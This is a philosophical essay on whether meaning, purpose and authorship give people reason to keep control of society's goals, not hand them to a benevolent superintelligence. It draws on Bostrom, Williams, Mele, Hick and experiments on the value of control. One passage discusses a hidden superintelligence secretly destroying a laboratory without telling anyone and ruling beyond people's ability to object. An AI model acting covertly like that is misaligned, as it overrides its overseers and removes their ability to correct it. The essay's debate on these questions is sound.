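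It is less clear whether such lives would be meaningful. Bostrom discusses Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life involves orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts were redundant could no longer do that. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and he develops a theory on which this can be enough for a meaningful life.

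Hammerton thinks Bostrom explores these questions well but leaves too much unsettled. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but he does not show that they would, because he gives no account of how to weigh different sources of value against each other. He also does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

These omissions matter for the question of control. The people in Bostrom's utopia could invent their own challenges or let an AI invent them, and might enjoy both equally. We would need the kind of account that Hammerton finds missing to say whether inventing their own would make their lives more meaningful, and by how much.

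Being needed would be the hardest source of meaning to preserve. Lederman thinks work that meets other people's important needs is clearly good in itself, and that everyone should agree its end would be a loss. But he also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease and suffering because it took away your chance to be a hero. People can be needed in this way only if others lack something, so preserving this source of meaning would require keeping others in need, which would be perverse.

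Choosing ends is different, because people still have to do it when nobody lacks anything. Residents of a city without poverty or illness would still have to choose between quiet streets and lively ones, and they could value making that choice without wishing for anyone to suffer.

Lederman argues that other goods would more than make up for the end of needed work. Friends and families could still love each other. People could enjoy better art than any human has made. They could also understand more about the world, and he thinks some understanding is valuable even if a machine reached it first.

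As Scripter reports, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think full automation would deprive workers of even the chance to strive for valuable results, because trying would make no sense. They call this a striving gap. But they also emphasise a source of meaning beyond work, passive experience. Someone listening to a symphony does not have to produce anything, so it doesn't matter that a machine could compose a better one.

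Lederman's account of purpose relies partly on what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games, voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Chess is a game in this sense, and so is skiing to the South Pole when one could fly. A player has to make an effort and accept the goal freely, but she need not have invented the goal, since hardly anyone who loves chess would enjoy it more if they had made up the rules.

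One reader of the essay objected that sport is a misleading comparison, because people watch a high jumper to see a human being jump but value art for the finished work. Lederman replied that people might change what they value in art. They might, but a novelist who wanted readers could not bring about that change alone.

Lederman also says that "no machine can take away" the task of self-fashioning, or creating one's own character, tastes and way of living. This is the only item on his list that plainly involves choosing ends. He may be too confident, because if an AI decided what each person should care about and arranged her life accordingly, her character would be at least partly the AI's creation.

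### Losses that other sources cannot replace

Lederman expects to grieve for work even though he thinks a world without it could be much better. He does not grieve for calculation by hand, although the Victorian mathematician William Shanks spent years on a table of numbers that a machine could later produce in a day. Losing work seems to him more like the death of the dialects in the Italian valley where his in-laws live, which have words for each stage of preparing chestnuts. Even the old people there don't want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal, but he thinks they can reasonably grieve for the language.

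Many writers say that people who lose their jobs to AI can find meaning in sport, hobbies, family or politics, and that some of these may be better sources than work. In his 2026 paper, Scripter accepts that these sources exist but denies that everyone can draw meaning from them.

One reason is that in a society that treats a job as proof that someone is a respectable adult, losing a job also means losing status, routine and colleagues. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link rising "deaths of despair" in the United States to the decline of working-class jobs and the way of life built on them. Their research suggests how much can depend on work, though it is not about AI.

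The other reason, a personal one, is that meaning grows out of projects and commitments that people build up over years. A man who has driven lorries for thirty years, and thinks of himself as a trucker, can't make music matter to him in the same way just by deciding that it should. If self-driving lorries arrived quickly, he would suffer what Scripter calls a meaning whack, the sudden loss of a source of meaning in a life. If they replaced truckers altogether, there would also be a meaning wipe, the loss of a whole kind of source, so he could not find a similar job elsewhere.

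This account also suggests that people don't always choose their ends. Few truckers chose trucking as the purpose of their lives; they came to care about it by doing it. An end may become someone's own through a long history with it as well as through a decision, and a machine could not give people that history by assigning them a new goal, however good.

Scripter's argument applies to people whose lives revolve around deciding what society should aim at. A woman who has campaigned for thirty years to protect a forest would lose her project if an AI began to settle such questions, even if it protected the forest. Friendship and music might not replace what she had lost, however good they were. But Scripter limits his argument to a period of transition. Both he and Lederman accept that people who grow up in a world without work may not miss it; similarly, the campaigner's grandchildren might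 not miss campaigning.

### What each source requires

The table sorts the sources by what they require of people. "Control over ends" means people must choose their aims. "Activity" means they must do something themselves, although someone else may choose the aim. The sorting is rough. For example, a marriage that a machine arranged could be loving, but a couple who never got to decide together how to live would be missing something.

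| Source of meaning | What it requires | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility for what people aim at | Control over ends | People who only carry out a choice are not responsible for it in the same way |
| Self-fashioning | Control over one's own ends | A character that someone else designed is less one's own creation |
| Achievement | Activity | The person has to contribute to the result, usually at some cost |
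| Being needed | Activity | It has to make a difference to someone, so a better machine can end it |
| Relationships | Activity | People have to care for each other, but not better than a machine could |
| Understanding | Activity | The person has to follow the reasoning but need not be the first to find it |
| Play | Activity | The player has to accept the goal freely but need not invent it |
| Beauty | Neither | Attention is enough |

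## Do meaning and purpose give people a reason to keep control over goals?

People can shape who they are and be morally responsible for their aims only if they choose their ends for themselves. That alone does not give anyone a reason to turn down a machine that would choose better. A pickpocket's achievements depend on crowded trains, but that is no reason to keep trains crowded. The argument that meaning gives people a reason to keep control needs a further premise linking the two.

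1. Some valuable sources of meaning exist only if people are the authors of certain decisions about ends.
2. If a valuable source of meaning depends on people making a decision themselves, they have a pro tanto reason to keep that decision.
3. A handover would take some of these decisions away from them.
4. So people have a pro tanto reason not to hand over.

People who appeal to meaning usually leave step 2 unstated. Step 2 is a claim about value, so psychology alone can't establish it, but it is plausible because it matters who performs some acts. A man who has hurt his sister can ask a friend to help him word an apology. If he sends the friend to be sorry in his place, he has not apologised, however moving the friend is. Similarly, a machine might pick a better career for a woman than she would, but it can't make that career one she chose. This would be true however good the machine was,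 so this reason for keeping control does not depend on distrust of machines.

Step 3 is harder to apply than it looks because handover concerns a society's high-stakes decisions, while the examples that make step 2 attractive mostly concern one person's life. An argument that the woman should choose her own career might not show that parliament should choose the budget.

### Projects that give people a reason to go on

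The philosopher Bernard Williams asked what makes people want to stay alive. People have some desires only because they expect to be alive, such as wanting a dentist to treat a toothache. Other desires give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams called the undertakings that give people such a reason "ground projects". Someone who lost all of them might see no point in going on.

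Williams used this idea against moral theories on which people should always do whatever is best overall. Such a theory could require a man to give up what gives him an interest in the world, and Williams thought that at some point this requirement becomes unreasonable. In an earlier example, a weapons laboratory offers a job to George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical warfare. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more damage. Adding up the results suggests that George should accept. Williams objected that requiring him to accept on these grounds cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from.

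Suppose a superintelligence with good values assigned everyone's work and calculated that George would do the most good in the laboratory. Even if the calculation were correct, George would still have the reason Williams describes for refusing. This is a strong argument for leaving people in charge of their own deepest projects.

Ground projects give people a weaker reason to keep control over society's goals. A kind ruler could leave most of these projects alone, and the novelist could finish her novel no matter who set the government's budget. Machine rule would directly defeat a project only if the project was self-government. Some people have made self-government their project. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be British prime minister, said in 1905 that good government "could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". An Indian nationalist who had devoted his life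 to independence would not have thought that getting a wiser viceroy partly achieved his goal.

But most people who have ever lived had no say in collective decisions, and we have no reason to think their lives were meaningless. A thirteenth-century weaver could love her children, take pride in her cloth and worship God without having a say in how she was taxed.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer studied about 6,000 residents of Switzerland and found that people were more satisfied with their lives in cantons where citizens had stronger rights to call referendums. The difference was larger for citizens than for foreigners, who lived under the same laws but could not vote, so taking part seemed valuable in itself. However, in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues took more account of cultural differences between the cantons and found no robust effect. Both studies also measured satisfaction,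 which is not the same as meaning.

A defender of human control can reply that a handover would remove everybody's say at once. Now, anyone who comes to care about a forest can start a campaign to save it, and people who never campaign still live in a society where people argue and change their minds. They may value this, as people who never write can value living in a country with its own literature. But it is a more diffuse good than a ground project, and few people would say they could not go on without it.

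### Purposes that come from someone else

In a 1957 lecture called *The Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Kurt Baier imagined asking a man in livery at a garden party what his purpose was. Baier thought the question would be insulting because it treats the man like a gadget, a domestic animal or a slave. A corkscrew has a purpose because somebody made it for something, but we expect a person to have purposes of his own. Robert Nozick later imagined that humans might exist as food for important travellers between galaxies. That purpose would be useful, but learning of it would not make anyone's life meaningful.

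A benevolent machine would choose better purposes than that, and people might gladly accept them. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case that tests whether accepting a purpose is enough to make it one's own. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who came to love her subject over many years. Her equally talented colleague Beth has other interests. Their dean secretly has brainwashers replace Beth's values overnight with a copy of Ann's, and Beth wakes up eager to work as hard as Ann. Both women now endorse their lives wholeheartedly, but most people would say only Ann's devotion is her own.

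One could object that nobody chooses her values from nothing. Ann got hers from her genes, parents and teachers. Mele answers that Ann was able to assess those influences as they came, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do so. A girl whose mother gives her a violin also gets a purpose from somebody else, but she can come to hate the violin and stop playing. So a purpose that starts with another person or a machine can become one's own if it arrives in a way that leaves one able to judge and drop it.

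A superintelligence could satisfy this condition by offering people reasons instead of rewriting their brains. The online essay *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* examines when a person's decisions would still be her own. It considers all the life stories she might live under different influences and excludes those in which something rewrites her mind or an extremely skilled swindler misleads her. Her decisions in the remaining stories, taken together, count as her legitimate view. The essay concludes that superintelligence does not make human decisions unnecessary, because a process that never consults how she would decide is not following her decisions. If the machine helps her too much, the result is no longer mainly hers.

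This explains what went wrong with Beth. But the essay also allows the machine to do all its consulting by imagining what people would say, without asking them. Suppose it correctly works out that a woman would leave her husband if she thought about it for a year, and it files for divorce on her behalf that afternoon. She gets what she would have chosen, but most of us would say she hasn't made a choice.

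An AI might also draft a city's goals for the next twenty years, which the council then spends a month amending. The essay *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* argues that people who adjust an AI's draft are not its main authors, because they are responding to choices the AI has already made. It proposes a test in which someone hides the finished work and asks the person how she tried to meet the standards that have no single right answer, such as the quality of an argument. If she left all of that to an AI, she will have nothing to say.

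The council might do better on this test than the essay implies, because a month of amendments would give its members a lot to explain. Legislators rarely draft their own bills, but voters still hold them responsible for the laws they pass. If the council only corrected the spelling, though, its vote would do little to make the goals its own. So a formal power to approve goals is not enough if people no longer work out any of the goals themselves.

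The argument from assigned purposes applies mainly to individuals. A citizen can ignore her government's aims and devote herself to keeping bees. If a machine set only public goals, it would not assign her a purpose unless it also shaped what she wanted or left her nothing else to do. It might shape her wants unintentionally, since schools, jobs and prices all influence what people care about. People therefore have more reason to keep control over what children learn than over, say, the size of the state's copper reserves.

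### How much room would a good machine leave?

The philosopher of religion John Hick thought that even a perfectly good ruler would have a reason to hold back. In his theodicy, an explanation of why a good God permits evil, he argued that God allows evil and suffering so that people can develop into virtuous creatures (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Hick (1922—2012)*). Part of this account is what Hick called epistemic distance, meaning that the world is religiously ambiguous so that people are free to choose whether to know and love God (exapologist, 2008, *Notes on Hick’s “Soul-Making Theodicy”*). Hick thought that if God simply made people love him, there would be something "inauthentic" about their love (quoted in Peped, *Evaluating Hick’s idea of Epistemic Distance*).

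Samuel's Vox article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* applies this idea to AI. It begins with a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about a point of law. He makes a tree walk and a stream run backwards, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority overrules the voice. God laughs and says that his children have defeated him. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post uses the same story to answer people who ask why we should keep human deliberation if AI settles disputes more fairly than any judge.

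Several people Samuel interviewed agreed with Rabbi Yoshua. Joe Edelman, who works on aligning AI with what people value, said that an AI that figured everything out for us would rob us of the meaning of life. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said that even a godlike intelligence should not decide what people want, because human values come partly from emotion and are "not an external truth". A moral realist would reject Bengio's reason but could still accept Edelman's.

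Hick's idea of epistemic distance does not fit AI perfectly. His God keeps his distance by being hard to detect, and a machine could do that too. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Samuel that a superintelligence should perhaps destroy a certain laboratory in North Korea without telling anyone, provided most people would want it destroyed if they knew everything the superintelligence knew. Nobody would then have to choose whether to obey a machine that knew better. But people who want to make their own decisions, and not merely feel that they do, would be worse off under a hidden ruler because they could not even object. They need a powerful machine to refrain from making those decisions for them.

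If a machine holds back its help, people can die. Earp, in *God and the Problem of Evil*, argues that soul-making does not fully explain why God would permit the suffering and death of innocents. A machine that could stop a plague but let it spread so that people could become braver by coping with it would be monstrous. The online essay *The Solved World* therefore distinguishes relieving suffering from optimising lives. Curing diseases and ending poverty leave people with real decisions that can go wrong, such as whether to marry or change career, while steering everyone towards the best marriage and career takes those decisions away. The essay admits that nobody can say in advance where relief ends and optimisation begins.

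A good machine might draw this distinction for itself. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's view that if a superintelligence were godlike in intelligence and benevolence, people should just ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. If authorship is an important part of a good life, such a machine would know this and make sure people had plenty of it. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about political freedom.

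*The Solved World* replies that freedom a machine has decided to preserve is not freedom. The areas the machine sets aside for human choice would be "enclosures", however large and comfortable, because the machine would have decided how much choice people should have.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer describes such an enclosure from the keeper's side, with humans serving ants as a superintelligence might serve us. In one story, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. Perhaps the ants would have liked to settle other planets, even in slightly different anthills, but nobody can ask them. In another story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do, but can't agree on how to interpret the ants. The first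 story resembles the compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs take the rest. That compromise would leave people as free as they are now, but the AIs might also close off possibilities that people would have valued and could not imagine.

These replies show that room to act by someone else's permission is not control, but such room may still support meaning. Finland belonged to the Russian Empire for most of the nineteenth century, but the tsars let it have its own laws, its own currency and, from 1863, a parliament that met regularly. Finns who built schools and wrote laws in those years chose and did that work themselves, although it all depended on the tsar. This permission supported a great deal of meaningful public life, but it did not last. In 1899 Nicholas II claimed the power to make laws for Finland without its parliament's consent.

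If meaning needs only real choices with real effects, people could have it under a machine that never withdrew its permission. The remaining objection would be that the machine still dominated them. The Talmud suggests a middle arrangement, in which people have more than permission but less than ultimate power. It explains that God had already given the law to people at Sinai, and that the law itself tells judges to follow the majority. On this reading, the sages had a freedom that God could not take back. It is doubtful that a superintelligence could give anything away so completely, since it would still have the power to break its word.

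### Caring about what is good, or about one's own values

Bentham's Bulldog asks why people should be so attached to the values they happen to have. Philosophers distinguish caring about the good *de re*, which means caring about particular things that are good, from caring about it *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever turns out to be good. An environmentalist who cares about preserving nature may be unmoved if a reflective AI discovers that some other moral aim is better, but he thinks the discovery ought to move her.

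He compares her to someone about to drink a liquid without knowing it is poisoned. That person has a reason not to drink it, because they would not want to if they knew more. Similarly, if you know that further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you have a reason to pursue it now. On many views, moral truths describe what people would care about if they reflected ideally. He adds that a true moral claim, by definition, describes something you should care about.

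Some people doubt that there are moral truths and fear that reflection would force their values into a neat but repellent system. He replies that if rationality requires coherent values, they should welcome the pressure towards coherence. If it doesn't, he argues, an AI that is good at philosophy will see nothing special about coherence and won't insist on it.

The poison example doesn't fully support his conclusion. The drinker wants to live both before and after he learns about the poison, so the new information corrects only his choice of means. The environmentalist, however, would have to change a final goal. She may still have some reason to do so if she would agree after careful thought, but different ways of reflecting might lead her to different goals, as Conitzer's council found with the ants. The dilemma also leaves out people who value coherence only up to a point. Someone can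 remove contradictions from her moral views without accepting a horrifying conclusion just to make them tidier.

Philosophers have also questioned whether good people mainly care about the good *de dicto*. Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives, he has had "one thought too many". In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about honesty, their families and their friends, and that caring only about doing whatever is right is a kind of fetish.

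But some concern for the good, whatever it is, seems necessary for moral progress. A slave-owner who cared only about his family and his estate would have had little reason to ask whether slavery was wrong. The best people probably love particular things and are also willing to learn that they have been wrong.

If Bentham's Bulldog is right that people should pursue what is truly good, they have no reason to protect their present values just because those values are theirs. But making one's own decisions may itself be truly good. If it is, someone who cares only about the good has a reason to want people to make their own decisions, and the argument against protecting present values doesn't refute that reason.

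How people come to do what is right may also matter. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people have good reason not to rely on others' word about moral questions, because acting well involves understanding why an act is right. A man who gives up meat because a machine told him to may do the right thing, but he can't explain the reason to his children or apply it to a new case. This is a reason for machines to teach people ethics, but a weaker reason to let people act on their mistakes while they learn, especially if someone else suffers for it.

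### How much would authorship have to be worth?

Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The value of making our own decisions determines how much worse they can be before staying in charge is a mistake.

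Suppose a machine makes the right decision 95% of the time and people do so 80% of the time. Let *S* be the stakes, meaning how much better the right decision is than the wrong one, and let *A* be the value of people deciding for themselves. Keeping control is better overall if

0.80 × *S* + *A* > 0.95 × *S*

which means that *A* must be greater than 0.15 × *S*. The table compares authorship with a fixed value of 30 and authorship worth 20% of the stakes.

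| Stakes | Expected loss from keeping control | If authorship is worth 30 | If authorship is worth 20% of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | Keep control | Keep control (20) |
| 1,000 | 150 | Hand over | Keep control (200) |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | Hand over | Keep control (2,000) |

A fixed value is always outweighed once the stakes are high enough, in this case above 200. This is awkward for defenders of human control because they most want to keep the important decisions.

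Making our own decisions probably becomes more valuable as the decisions become more important. Choosing whether to have children matters more to a couple than choosing a sofa. But a decision's stakes can rise without the decision becoming more meaningful. If ten times as many people start using a bridge, a mistake in its design becomes far more harmful, but choosing the design adds no more to anyone's life than before.

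The number of people affected matters too. If a million people share a decision that affects only themselves, both the harm from mistakes and the value of authorship can grow with the population. Each person's share in the decision then has to be worth more than 15% of what is at stake for that person. Bentham's Bulldog instead considers a handover that benefits at least a billion digital minds for each human who loses a say. With the same success rates, one person's say would have to be worth more than 150 million times what is at stake for one digital mind. No single life plausibly contains that much meaning, so anyone who accepts his figures and counts those minds equally should accept his conclusion.

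One person's pursuit of meaning can also harm others on a smaller scale. Suppose a machine has found a cure for malaria and a researcher asks it to keep quiet so that she can find the cure herself. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so more than 1,600 people would die for each day of delay. She has a real reason to want the discovery, but it gives those people no reason to wait. The same is true of collective choices, such as the town's vote to empty its sewage into a river.

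One could reply that authorship is a limit on what anyone may do, rather than one good to weigh against others. Most people think a surgeon may not take a healthy man's organs without his consent, even to save five patients. Similarly, it might be wrong to take decisions away from people even when this would produce better results. But such a limit only protects people from others taking control from them. They may still choose to give it up, just as the man may choose to donate a kidney, so the limit doesn't settle whether they should. Many who accept such limits also think people may break them to prevent a catastrophe.

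The calculation is more favourable to human control if people can take advice. Suppose they follow the machine's recommendation in nine cases out of ten and are right 80% of the time in the rest. Their overall success rate is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935

Authorship now needs to be worth only 1.5% of the stakes. People could have a good deal of authorship to protect if they examined a machine's reasons before agreeing, but little if they accepted nearly all of its recommendations without thinking. The comparison is less favourable to keeping control if people ignore the advice precisely when they are most likely to be wrong, as Bentham's Bulldog expects.

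Some decisions may have no best answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls them hard choices, and Samuel gives the example of a woman who wants to be a nun and also wants to be a mother. If neither life is better and the two aren't exactly equal, she has no right answer to discover and has to commit herself to one of them. Chang expects that a well-aligned AI would tell humans only that they have to decide, and she welcomes this. The machine would have no advantage in such cases, so if authorship has any value, people should make these choices themselves. Many choices about a society's ends may be like this, such as how much to spend on space exploration and how much on the arts. But the machine would still be better at spotting options that are worse than the others, and people may call a choice hard just because they dislike the answer.

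### What people give up for control

Experiments show that many people will pay to keep control. In *The Control Premium*, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also measured how likely participants thought they and their partners were to be right. Given these beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

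Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the value of control in another way. A player could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let another player make both choices. Each player stated the minimum effort the other would have to make for them to give up control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up were two gambles that the player found equally attractive. Later, the players valued the same gambles with no decision attached. On average, they valued the gamble that came from giving up control about 17% more, so they had been sacrificing roughly that much to stay in charge. They sacrificed more when more money was at stake.

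In the earlier example, keeping control means giving up 0.15 of an expected 0.95, or about 16%, slightly more than the average participant in the quiz experiment would give up. By Bartling and colleagues' measure, the machine's option is worth about 19% more than the human one, also slightly above the average on that measure. So typical participants would hand over control, but by a small margin, and many would not.

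These comparisons are only illustrative, because the experiments involved small sums and human partners. In both, the goal was to earn money, and participants paid to control how they pursued it. We can't tell from these results whether people would pay much more to choose their own goals, or would care less about goals they share with millions of strangers.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) studied reactions to machines more directly in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Across several studies, people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They were more willing to accept a machine that only gave advice. But they disliked machines deciding partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel, so the aversion might weaken if they came to believe that a machine could. The studies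 also usually compared the machine with another human, such as a doctor, so people could prefer the doctor without wanting to make the decision themselves.

Philosophers often cite a thought experiment from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as evidence that people want more than pleasant experiences. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing everything was real. He thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them.

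In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them that their real lives were in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% stayed, and when he told them that in real life they were rich artists in Monaco, 50% stayed. If people cared mainly about reality, far more should have left for Monaco, so part of the usual reluctance to plug in may be a preference for the life they already have.

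Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of their participants would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them better experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities. People seem much more willing to accept technology that helps them live their lives than technology that replaces those lives.

Nozick's less famous result machine is a closer match for handover than his experience machine. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced, so it involves no illusion. He found such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. The studies of the experience machine don't show how many people would share his reaction, because someone who refuses that machine may be objecting only to the illusion.

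### Does wanting control give people a reason to keep it?

Even if nearly everyone values control for its own sake, that fact alone doesn't logically imply anything about what they ought to do. Followers of Hume can add the premise that wanting something for its own sake normally gives a person a reason to pursue it, as long as the desire doesn't rest on a mistake. Someone who thinks reasons are independent of desires will treat the preference only as evidence that control is valuable, much as a novel's popularity is some evidence that it is good.

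On both views, it matters whether the desire for control comes from an error. In a 1975 study, Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets for a dollar each and later asked buyers how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while those who were given one wanted $1.96, even though choosing could not have improved their chances. Owens and colleagues reduced the influence of such errors on their results by measuring participants' beliefs about who would answer correctly, and people still paid for control.

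Evolution might also explain the desire for control. Animals that controlled their own food and movements probably survived more often, so humans may want control even where it is useless. But evolution also explains why parents love their children, and few parents conclude that they have no reason to love them. An evolutionary explanation makes people's feelings weaker evidence about value, but it does not show that the feelings are mistaken.

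Another test is whether people would still want control after living without it. De Brigard's results suggest that they might not, since people tend to prefer the life they are used to. Like Beth, who would vote to keep her new values, people who grew up under a good machine might be as reluctant to end its rule as we are to begin it. Their contentment would not show that they had lost nothing, because the machine would have helped to shape what they wanted.

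John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. Few adults who have run their own lives want their parents to take over again, even if their parents would choose better, which is some evidence that authorship matters in private life. The evidence is less clear for public life. Few former colonies have asked to be colonies again, although Mayotte voted in 1976 to stay with France after the other Comoro islands became independent. But colonial governments were rarely both wiser and kinder than the governments that replaced them, so these cases are weak evidence of how people would feel about a ruler that was both.
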